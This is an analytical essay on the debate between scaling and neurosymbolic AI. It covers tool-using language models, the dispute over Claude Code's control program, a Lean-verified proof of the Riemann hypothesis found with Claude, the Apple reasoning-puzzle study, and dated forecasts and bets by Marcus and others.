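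Proofs also still had to be checked. In 2024, Lean verified AlphaProof's solutions before any person read them, but in 2025 and 2026 human graders determined whether the proofs were right. Human grading works for six proofs of a page or two. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has spent years promoting Lean, told Fortune (2026) in July that a delicate 150-page proof was still beyond AI, because language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler. Four months later, that limit on length no longer held, and Lean did the checking.

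### Language models that call tools

Most people who use a neurosymbolic system today probably do so unknowingly, when a chatbot writes and runs a short program. The model writes Python code, an ordinary interpreter executes it, and the output goes back into the model's context. AlphaProof's entry in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad also relied on this method. Several problems required an answer as well as a proof, so a Gemini model with access to Python proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

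Here the model writes the program, whereas in DeepProbLog a person writes it and the network fills in the symbols. This means nobody has to formalise each new task by hand, which was one of the main practical burdens of differentiable logic. The human contribution is the Python language, which was not designed with AI in mind.

A tool helps most where the model alone is weak, as on He and Wang's zebra puzzles, where a solver raised GPT-4o's score sevenfold. When OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025, it reported that the model scored 92.7 percent without tools on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000, and 99.5 percent with Python. Python removed more than nine-tenths of the errors, but the gain in points was small because the model already scored so high without it. The contest also suits code unusually well, since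 a program can try every case in many of the problems. Neither comparison shows how a current model would do on work that is hard to solve by brute force.

In "Tools Are All You Need", Kautz claims that a language model with reasoning tools is sufficient for "true artificial intelligence". The paper appeared as an invited paper in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (Nerode and Liu, 2024), and his University of Virginia page, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, lists it as a 2025 article in *AI Magazine*. In his account, language models already handle fast, intuitive thinking, including translation between English and logic. Slow, deliberate reasoning can go to theorem provers and planners, which people have worked on for 70 years. A neural network could in principle imitate a theorem prover, but he calls building one that way "computationally perverse".

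His evidence is a case study with GPT-4, long since replaced, and a solver that looks for truth values satisfying a formula. The first puzzle has three houses, three owners and three pets, and the dog must not live next to the cat. On its own, GPT-4 listed the correct arrangement as one of two possibilities, then chose the other, which put the dog next to the cat. With the solver, it translated the clues correctly and got the right answer.

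GPT-4 made mistakes on the next two puzzles. In one about four ambassadors, it left out the unstated condition that no two of them share a property, so the formula had too many solutions. Kautz added a general explanation of such puzzles to the prompt, and the translation then worked. The last puzzle asked whether a conclusion follows from some premises. To test that with this kind of solver, one adds the negation of the conclusion and checks that no solution exists. GPT-4 added the conclusion itself, which tests only whether the conclusion is compatible with the premises. The solver would have found a solution, and a reader could have taken that for a "yes". That answer is correct, but the test doesn't justify it, a problem similar to the reasoning shortcuts in trained systems.

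Every failure with the solver came from the translation, not the logic engine, and a person who understood logic made each repair. The three puzzles support the claim that a person can teach a model to use a reasoning engine by writing a paragraph of English, whereas differentiable logic would require a new program and a training run. Better models should need fewer such paragraphs. Three puzzles are too few to support a claim about intelligence in general.

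*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that running programs brings explicit symbols into a model's reasoning, and compares feedback from tools to neurosymbolic learning. But models choose tools inconsistently, early errors can spread through later steps, and the interfaces break easily. These coordination problems get worse as the number of tools grows, and a faster logic engine would not solve them.

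### The dispute over Claude Code

When a user asks Claude Code to change some software, a control program sends Claude the request and a list of available tools. Claude replies with text or a tool call to open a file, edit it or run the tests. If the user's settings permit the call, the control program carries it out and returns the output. This process repeats until the work is finished.

In April 2026, Marcus argued that the leaked source code of Claude Code vindicated him. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* describes a 3,167-line "kernel" with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, which he called "straight out of classical symbolic AI". He wrote that Anthropic had found it could not leave pattern matching to a language model when the result has to be right. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling, and that investors should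 take note.

The obvious reply is that Marcus was describing ordinary software. Programs that handle user input, permissions and errors are full of if-then branches, and nobody calls a web browser symbolic AI for having them. We also can't tell from the branches why the engineers wrote them. Checking a condition in code is much faster and cheaper than calling a language model, so an engineer would choose it even if the model never made a mistake. Marcus also concedes in a footnote that the symbolic code "is a mess", which makes it an unlikely source of the product's strength.

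The combination was not new either. OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and quoted what it found, dates from December 2021. TechTalks' *The evolution of LLM tool-use from API calls to agentic applications* (2025) starts its history after that, with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. A reader who broadly agrees with Marcus commented under his post that GPT-3 had simple text filters around it almost from the start. If such additions make a system neurosymbolic, nearly every commercial language model has been neurosymbolic, including those that Marcus criticised for years as products of pure scaling.

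Testing his causal claim requires a comparison that holds one part fixed while the other changes. A small open-source agent called mini-SWE-agent comes close to providing one. The SWE-agent research project on automated programming released it in 2025. Its core is about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is a command line. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real bug reports, it fixed about 65 percent of the problems when running Claude Sonnet 4 and about 22 percent when running the older GPT-4o. The symbolic part was the same in both runs, so the difference came from the model. A control program about a thirtieth the length of Marcus's kernel was enough for a good result.

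Part of Marcus's argument survives the comparison. Even the smallest agent has a command line where it can run compilers and test suites, and without them the model would have to guess whether its changes worked. These tools are symbolic in every sense, and people wrote them, so Marcus has good reason to say that a system which calls code is asking symbolic AI "to do an important part of the work". He is less convincing when he attributes the advance to the branches in the control program, or treats it as an alternative to scaling, because the tools became this useful only once the models were good enough to use them.

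### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function can equal zero. The locations of those zeros determine how closely the count of prime numbers follows a known formula. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper.

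*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's statement about who did what. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". For example, the argument applies one construction repeatedly, and Claude suggested repeating it √X times for a sum of length X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He and Claude then translated the arguments into Lean.

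The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct and explained why anyone can trust it even though nobody has read it. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and not something easier under the same name. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted every step. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

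Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker got through the whole proof in under 28 minutes. He ran his checks with Claude Code. By contrast, mathematicians are still working through Alessandro Maria Masullo's human-written draft of a different proof, which is about 900 pages long.

Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" two days after its release, but credited much of it to people and symbolic tools. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he wrote that it depended on Alpöge's talent, on Lean and on Mathlib, which hundreds if not thousands of people had built up to more than two million lines. Few other fields have anything comparable or allow a computer to verify an answer. He therefore compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, an astonishing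 use of brute force that led to little outside chess.

The size of the new code seems at first to count against him. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that 17 million lines is probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written. The new code is nearly 90 percent of the combined total when added to Mathlib's two million lines, so the human-written library looks small compared with the machine-written code built on it.

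But Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that the real figure was about 60,000 and that he had inflated the proof for fun. He added that most of it was probably unnecessary. The line count is therefore weak evidence of who deserves the credit.

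Without Mathlib, Alpöge and Claude would have had to define the function, state the hypothesis and build up much of the standard mathematics for the proof themselves. A capable model could perhaps write all that, but outsiders would then have to check that the definitions meant what they should. Mathlib made this unnecessary because people had vetted it over a long period. Without Lean, referees would have faced 60,000 pages from a kind of system known for producing plausible filler, and there was no prospect of finding enough of them to check it. Marcus is right that the symbolic part was indispensable for knowing that the proof is correct.

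The evidence that Lean contributed to the discovery is weaker. Marcus describes Lean as a "solving system", but in the certification it only checked steps that Alpöge and Claude had supplied. In his account of the breakthrough, Alpöge discusses mathematical ideas and mentions that he and Claude "also" produced a Lean version. Earlier, in August 2026, Anthropic announced a smaller advance on the same function, which Claude had described in an ordinary paper. Two mathematicians examined the paper while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version, so the formal proof confirmed a discovery Claude had already written up. Still, Claude may have relied on Lean's error messages during the months of work on the hypothesis itself, and its training may have included Lean, as AlphaProof's did. The public accounts don't show how much either contributed.

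The comparison with Deep Blue fits poorly because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and runs other people's proof checks. Marcus's point about verification is stronger. Lean can't check a medical diagnosis or a business plan, so a method that depends on quick, certain checking may not carry over to such fields.

Mathlib is also an awkward case for Sutton's view of built-in knowledge. People formalised its mathematics by hand, line by line, as Cyc's staff did with common sense. Unlike Cyc's common-sense rules, which had to allow for exceptions and vague concepts, a theorem in Mathlib stays true in every later use. The library became more valuable as models grew, first as training material for AlphaProof and then as the basis for Claude's proof. Mathematicians wrote it for other mathematicians, and no one had to make it differentiable.

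## Forecasts: what each side predicted about reasoning in large models

In October 2025, *Game over. AGI is not imminent* (Marcus, 2025) counted an overhyped claim about AI and mathematics among the signs that language models were not "the royal road" to general intelligence. Thirteen months later, Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus still says that AGI has not arrived, and his forecast was too loose for the proof to refute it. Many forecasts in this dispute are equally loose, but they are worth checking because a claim made in advance can turn out wrong, while every explanation of the past was built to fit it.

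The forecasts were about whether large networks would learn to reason as they grew or would need symbolic parts. Hardly anyone made a dated forecast about differentiable logic itself. Whether large networks need symbolic parts matters for the compute explanation, which assumes that plain networks eventually learn to do what the logic was supposed to do for them.

### Marcus's three claims

Since 2018 Marcus has defended three claims that are easy to confuse. He says that scaling alone (more data, parameters and computation for the same kind of training) won't produce general intelligence, that neural networks will keep making particular kinds of error, and that AI will need symbolic parts. He could be right about scaling but wrong about symbols if networks needed a new training method that didn't use them.

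In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) described ten challenges and wrote that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach AGI. Only AGI from deep learning alone could refute that. The challenges are barely forecasts, because most of them, as listed in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), include the words "thus far". For example, deep learning thus far has struggled with open-ended inference and cannot tell causation from correlation.

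Some of Marcus's examples can still be checked. He invented the word "schmister" for a sister over 10 but under 21. He noted that a person can use the word at once, but that deep learning "currently lacks a mechanism" for learning abstractions from a definition. In May 2020, the GPT-3 paper showed the model using made-up words sensibly in new sentences after reading one definition of each. OpenAI had not built in a mechanism for definitions. GPT-3 was mostly a much larger GPT-2 trained on more text.

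Marcus also relied on Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who found in 2017 that recurrent networks, then a common design for language, failed on tasks that required recombining familiar parts in new ways. In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a transformer could match people on tests of this kind after training on a long series of small artificial languages that rewarded recombination. The weakness was therefore not inherent in neural networks, but a special training scheme removed it here, rather than greater size.

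Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, described a small network that learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even, and so end in 0. When given 1111, it outputs 1110, because gradient descent adjusts the weights leading into each output separately and the last output has never had to produce a 1. A person sees one rule for all the digits, but this network can't apply what it learns about one digit to another. Transformers apply the same weights at every position, so they don't have this exact fault. Marcus used the example to illustrate a wider problem, that networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it.

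Marcus found many errors in GPT-2. When a prompt described dropping clothes off at the dry cleaner's and asked where they were, GPT-2 generated "at my mom's house". When two of six frogs left a log and three joined, it gave the total as seventeen. Marcus blamed the lack of an explicit internal model that keeps track of where things are. He wrote that systems that don't reason over such models "will forever resemble GPT-2".

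Larger models then stopped making the errors Marcus had listed, one list after another. In August 2020 Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a new list for GPT-3. In one example, someone drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continues the story by saying that the person dies. Later models get these examples right too. Individual errors have been a poor guide to what the next model would do, although models are still unreliable in general.

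The word "forever" makes Marcus's sentence about GPT-2 his riskiest forecast, and on an ordinary reading it has failed. Language model developers did not build in the structured world models he asked for, yet their systems no longer resemble GPT-2. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote, in a note that Willison (2026) quotes, that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks, and that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

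Marcus can still defend his forecast, because a network may form an internal model by itself. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the transformer's next moves changed to match the altered board. If learned models like this satisfy Marcus's condition, his forecast still stands, but it gives nobody a reason to build such models by hand.

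In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (March 2022), Marcus questioned the scaling laws in two central paragraphs, which he later reprinted in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). He argued that scale had improved the prediction of words, which is not comprehension, and that the trend was only an observation that "might not hold forever", much like Moore's law. Further large gains from bigger models would count against his title, and one came within months, when OpenAI showed GPT-4 to Bill Gates in August 2022. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus accepts GPT-4 as a huge advance across the board, though he says he had been agnostic about how many more such leaps would come. He also admits that he did not anticipate in the essay how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing reports from web searches, might work. His point about the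 scaling laws was safer. By late 2024 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, was also saying that they were not physical laws.

### What the scaling side predicted

The paper that Marcus was attacking promised less than the slogan that grew out of it, "scale is all you need". In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues measured how well language models predict the next word, using the same kind of loss as in the digit exercise. When neither data nor training time held a model back, the loss followed

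L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Ten times as many parameters lower the loss by about 16 percent. Going from GPT-2's 1.5 billion to GPT-3's 175 billion should lower it by about 30 percent. The formula does not mention reasoning. Kaplan and colleagues left open how far a lower loss would translate into better performance on language tasks, and they expected the trend to level off eventually.

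A loss curve that flattened early would have refuted the scaling forecasts. Instead, OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also said that some abilities remained hard to predict.

Others predicted that reasoning would emerge as loss fell. In "The Scaling Hypothesis", from May 2020, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that if developers kept enlarging a suitable network, "ever more sophisticated behavior" would emerge by itself. A model first learns what is easy to learn, such as spelling, grammar and common phrases. The remaining errors occur where the next word depends on something harder. For instance, a model has to add and subtract to predict how many frogs are on the log, so training it to reduce the last bit of loss also pushes it to reason. If loss kept falling while reasoning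 did not improve, that would count against the hypothesis.

Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2020 that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything", but he expected this to take "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs", including some in reasoning. People who quote him often omit that condition. Because he set no deadline and did not limit what new ideas might be needed, almost no evidence could disprove his forecast.

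Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, made a less hedged forecast in May 2022 when he wrote "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He didn't mean size alone, since his list of remaining work included making models safer and more efficient as well as bigger, improving memory and finding new kinds of data. In the same exchange he dismissed philosophy about symbols, which he argued are tools in the world that large networks can create and handle. Language models now write and run programs, which fits that remark well. But "the game is over" was premature as a forecast of the work left to do, because the method behind today's reasoning models came later.

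The blogger Scott Alexander made the scaling side's most testable forecast. In June 2022, he replied to Marcus's collections of model errors by arguing that larger models would fix them, and he bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would improve. Image generators could then draw a woman, a raven and a key, but they mixed up who was holding what. The bet used five elaborate scenes, with ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model got every detail of at least three scenes right at least once. He declared victory after three months with images from Google's Imagen, then withdrew the claim when readers disputed it. In July 2025, he reported that he had won with images from GPT-4o.

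The outcome is evidence against the claim that this kind of error would persist. It is weaker evidence that increased size removed the error, because GPT-4o also uses a different method to generate images. It produces an image piece by piece within a language model, whereas the 2022 systems started from noise and refined the whole picture in steps.

### Kautz's forecast

In his 2020 lecture, published as "The Third AI Summer" (listed under 2022 on his University of Virginia page), Kautz judged type 6 the most promising of his six ways to combine networks and symbols. In this type, a neural network does the quick, intuitive work and calls a symbolic engine when a problem requires slow, deliberate reasoning.

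A symbolic engine isn't differentiable, so backpropagation can't train a network through it. This was the obvious objection to the design, but the engine is already built and needs no training. The network only has to learn when to call the engine and what to pass to it, which it can learn from examples of good calls or from rewards for right answers.

Toolformer, which Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta published in February 2023, shows that a language model can learn to use tools that are not differentiable. They had the model insert trial calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text. They kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the text that contained them. No gradient passed through the calculator, so any program could have taken its place.

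Kautz's forecast could have failed if differentiable logic had grown large, which would have made type 5 the better choice, or if networks had become so good at combinatorial reasoning that calling an engine was pointless. There are signs of the second in the Olympiad proofs written in plain English and the planning tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved without tools. So far, though, developers keep giving their models more tools, and his forecast has held up better than most from 2020. It benefits from the looser reading of type 6, which counts a chatbot with a code interpreter.

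### The Apple puzzles

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking". They tested language models on four kinds of puzzle of gradually increasing size: the Towers of Hanoi, a checker-jumping game, a river crossing and rearranging stacked blocks. Some models wrote out long reasoning before answering, and others answered more directly. The direct models did about as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds failed completely on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, these models also began to reason less, although they had room to write more.

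Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, thought this confirmed his argument, made since 1998, that neural networks tend to generalize poorly outside their training range. He pointed out that Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with seven discs in fewer than 80 percent of its attempts, and with eight discs almost never, although Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957. Mirzadeh told him that the models did no better even when they were given the algorithm and only had to follow it. Marcus concluded that the chances of such models reaching AGI "seem truly remote".

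The collapse is too sudden to be explained by longer solutions containing more mistakes. Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2^n − 1 moves with n discs, so 127 moves for seven discs and 255 for eight. A model that solves the seven-disc game 80 percent of the time makes an error on about 0.18 percent of its moves. At that rate, it should still solve the eight-disc game 64 percent of the time.

Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed that the models had run out of tokens. Apple required them to write out every move and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. If a move takes ten tokens, the list needs about 41,000 tokens for 12 discs and 82,000 for 13. The failures at 13 to 20 discs, the largest number Apple tested, are therefore not evidence about reasoning. But the list for eight discs needs only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't directly explain the failures there. Some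 models did stop early with a note that the full list would be too long, which is a different fault from being unable to work out the next move.

Lawsen also noticed that river crossings with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three were impossible under the rules, yet Apple had scored the models as failing them. He later said that he had written his reply partly as a joke and that it contained errors, but he was right about the impossible crossings. When Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in July 2025 with only solvable crossings, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. On the Towers of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they could give the solution in stages.

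Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the moves, and they wrote correct ones for 15 discs. Defenders of language models take this to show that the models understood the puzzle and only stopped short of writing out all 32,767 moves. Marcus can answer that the program is symbolic. He had already written that models at best make up for their weaknesses "with outside symbolic code", and not reliably. He conceded that many people fail with eight discs, but said people invented computers to get long, tedious calculations right.

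In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant, a technology company, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no extended reasoning, to complete the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They gave the model the procedure, asked for one move at a time, and repeated each question until one answer led the vote by a set margin. A small language model can evidently carry out every step of the algorithm, so it fails over a long run because it loses its place. But an ordinary program kept track of the model's place and counted the votes, and Marcus could fairly call that program symbolic.

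Newer models have weakened the broader argument more than any of these replies have. Belle and Marcus cite the Apple study and suggest that language models may excel at tasks from their training data but struggle when the symbols are changed. They infer that a solver separate from the model is "unavoidable". Corrêa and colleagues ran a test close to this by scrambling the names in planning tasks. The scrambling hurt GPT-5's performance, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only a little. Less than a year after the Apple paper, Gemini nearly matched the best classical planner without using a solver.

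### Forecasts with a deadline

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024) sets out a bet on ten tasks between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. At these odds, Brundage's side is a good bet only for someone more than 91 percent sure of winning. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 percent chance of winning.

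Four of the ten tasks are things an ordinary adult might do, such as following the plot of a new film. Two require expert skill: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and turning proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The threshold is high, because even if AI manages the first six, Brundage needs two of the last four.

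Formalising proofs looks like his best chance. The test, defined in a footnote, requires the system to convert all 20 papers chosen from different areas of mathematics, though it may skip papers that depend on results missing from existing libraries. The Riemann proof doesn't meet these terms, because Claude and Alpöge formalised their own new argument. Still, 20 ordinary papers seem within reach of a system that helped produce millions of lines of Lean.

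The discovery task must be done "with little or no human involvement", which rules out the Riemann proof if Marcus is right that it required extensive guidance from Alpöge. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta* report that contrasts those months of guided work with the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. Those results meet this condition much better, but the judging panel would have to decide whether any of them is of Nobel calibre. The bet gives the panel broad discretion, so the outcome may depend on such decisions.

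Scaling enthusiasts have also made predictions that did not come true on time, as the retrospective *2025 in AI predictions* records. The table lists the other bets. The last row is the bet that Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, after Musk said he would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029.

| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
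|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander: an image generator will get three of five complex scenes right | 2022 | June 2025 | Correct, by Alexander's account |
| Elon Musk: AI will probably be smarter than any single human | 2024 | End of 2025 | Mostly false, according to the retrospective |
| Aidan McLau: 60 percent chance that an OpenAI o-series model solves a Millennium Prize problem | 2024 | End of 2025 | False; Claude and Alpöge solved one in November 2026 |
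| Marcus: no single system will do more than four of the ten tasks | 2025 | End of 2025 | No formal test |
| Brundage: AI will do at least eight of the ten | December 2024 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Musk: AGI by 2029 | 2022 | 2029 | Open; Musk did not take the bet |

McLau's miss is the most instructive because it shows that a forecast can get the date wrong and still describe the trend better than its critics do. He named the wrong company and was almost eleven months too early, so the forecast was false. But the Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and anyone who had dismissed the idea in January 2026 that AI would soon solve one of them would have been wrong.

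### Does reinforcement learning on checkable answers count as scaling?

The claim that scaling alone won't suffice is hard to judge because developers stopped relying on scaling alone. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published a detailed method for this kind of training with its R1 models.

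For R1-Zero, the simplest version, DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and gave it problems with known answers, but no examples of how to reason. The model wrote a group of solutions to each problem, and a simple rule checked whether each final answer was right. For programming problems, the check ran tests on the code. Suppose two of eight solutions are right and a right answer earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right solution a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the words of the right solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these weights. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

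The network's parameter count did not change, so Kaplan and colleagues' formula does not describe this gain. The planning results suggest a similar divide. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, solved more than half of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks, while GPT-4.1, which was not trained this way, solved about one in eighteen. OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, so other differences may have contributed. But if these figures are typical, the strong version of Gwern's hypothesis, in which reasoning emerges from prediction as networks grow, was too optimistic about prediction alone. Marcus, who wrote in December 2025 that it had failed as he said it would, was right to doubt it.

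He was less right about the remedy. In 2020 he had called for "a more fundamental rethink", built around explicit knowledge and cognitive models. Developers instead added reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Reinforcement learning is a decades-old general method that improves with more computation, the kind Sutton's essay recommends, so its use here counts as scaling in Sutton's sense, though not in the sense of the 2020 scaling laws.

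Marcus also claimed R1 for his own side, noting in his early 2025 review that it uses a "rule-based reward system" and exclaiming "Neurosymbolic for the win!" This stretches the term when the rule only compares a final answer with the correct one, because the rule then does no more than the label in an ordinary image classifier, which nobody calls neurosymbolic. The description is reasonable when the reward comes from a test suite or a proof checker, because a symbolic program then runs the model's code or checks the steps of its proof.

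Marcus's more useful forecast, made in February 2025, was that the method suited mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data, but was unlikely to work well in the open-ended real world. He repeated this after the Riemann proof. The most dramatic gains since then have come in mathematics, programming and planning, where a program can check the result. His forecast would be wrong if a model trained this way became as dependable in a field such as medical diagnosis.

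### Who changed their terms?

Critics accuse Marcus of retreating from "deep learning is hitting a wall" to "language models benefit from tools" and calling it the same claim. He denies it, and says in a post on X that he stated explicitly in both 2018 and 2022 that deep learning would need a supplement. He lists code interpreters, tool use and Claude Code as the supplement he meant. The old texts support the first of these claims. In the 2018 paper, he calls for other techniques in the abstract and writes that deep learning is not likely to disappear, "nor should it".

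Marcus has come to ask less of the symbolic part. In his 2020 paper he called for systems that keep a detailed, structured model of the world and use broad knowledge to reason about it. A coding agent with a command line has nothing of the kind built in. Yet on 12 May 2026 Marcus (2026) counted Claude Code's 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code and declared "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001". In April he had written more carefully that only the first of the four steps in his 2020 paper had come to pass and that the other three would follow "in time". That claim is consistent with the 2020 paper, but it leaves most of his programme unconfirmed.

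His target has also narrowed, from deep learning in 2018 and 2022 to, increasingly, "pure" language models since then. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predictions* includes the forecast that "Pure LLMs will still make stupid errors" in 2029, but allows that other architectures may do better. Since the leading products already run code and search the web, a defender could blame any future error on the neural part and credit any success to the rest. Belle and Marcus admit some of this difficulty in a footnote, where they leave open whether adding a Python interpreter makes a system neurosymbolic in the same way as adding a logic solver does.

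The scaling side has changed its position at least as much. In 2020, "scale" meant parameters, data and training computation. When gains from these slowed, Nadella and others pointed to a model's reasoning time as something new to scale, and the word now also covers reinforcement learning. Marcus quotes the Stanford Natural Language Processing group, which read OpenAI's early 2025 plans as an admission that simply scaling up was no longer working. Companies also tend to credit the model alone for what it achieves with tools. Belle and Marcus complain that this leads people to overestimate how well language models reason by themselves.

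On 27 May 2026, Marcus (2026) predicted that people would soon forget they had ever argued against neurosymbolic tools. Some people had, most prominently Hinton, but not everyone on the scaling side agreed with them. De Freitas had already described symbols as tools for large networks in 2022. "Scaling" and "neurosymbolic AI" have become such broad terms that Claude Code is a success for both, so its success could not count against either side's forecast.
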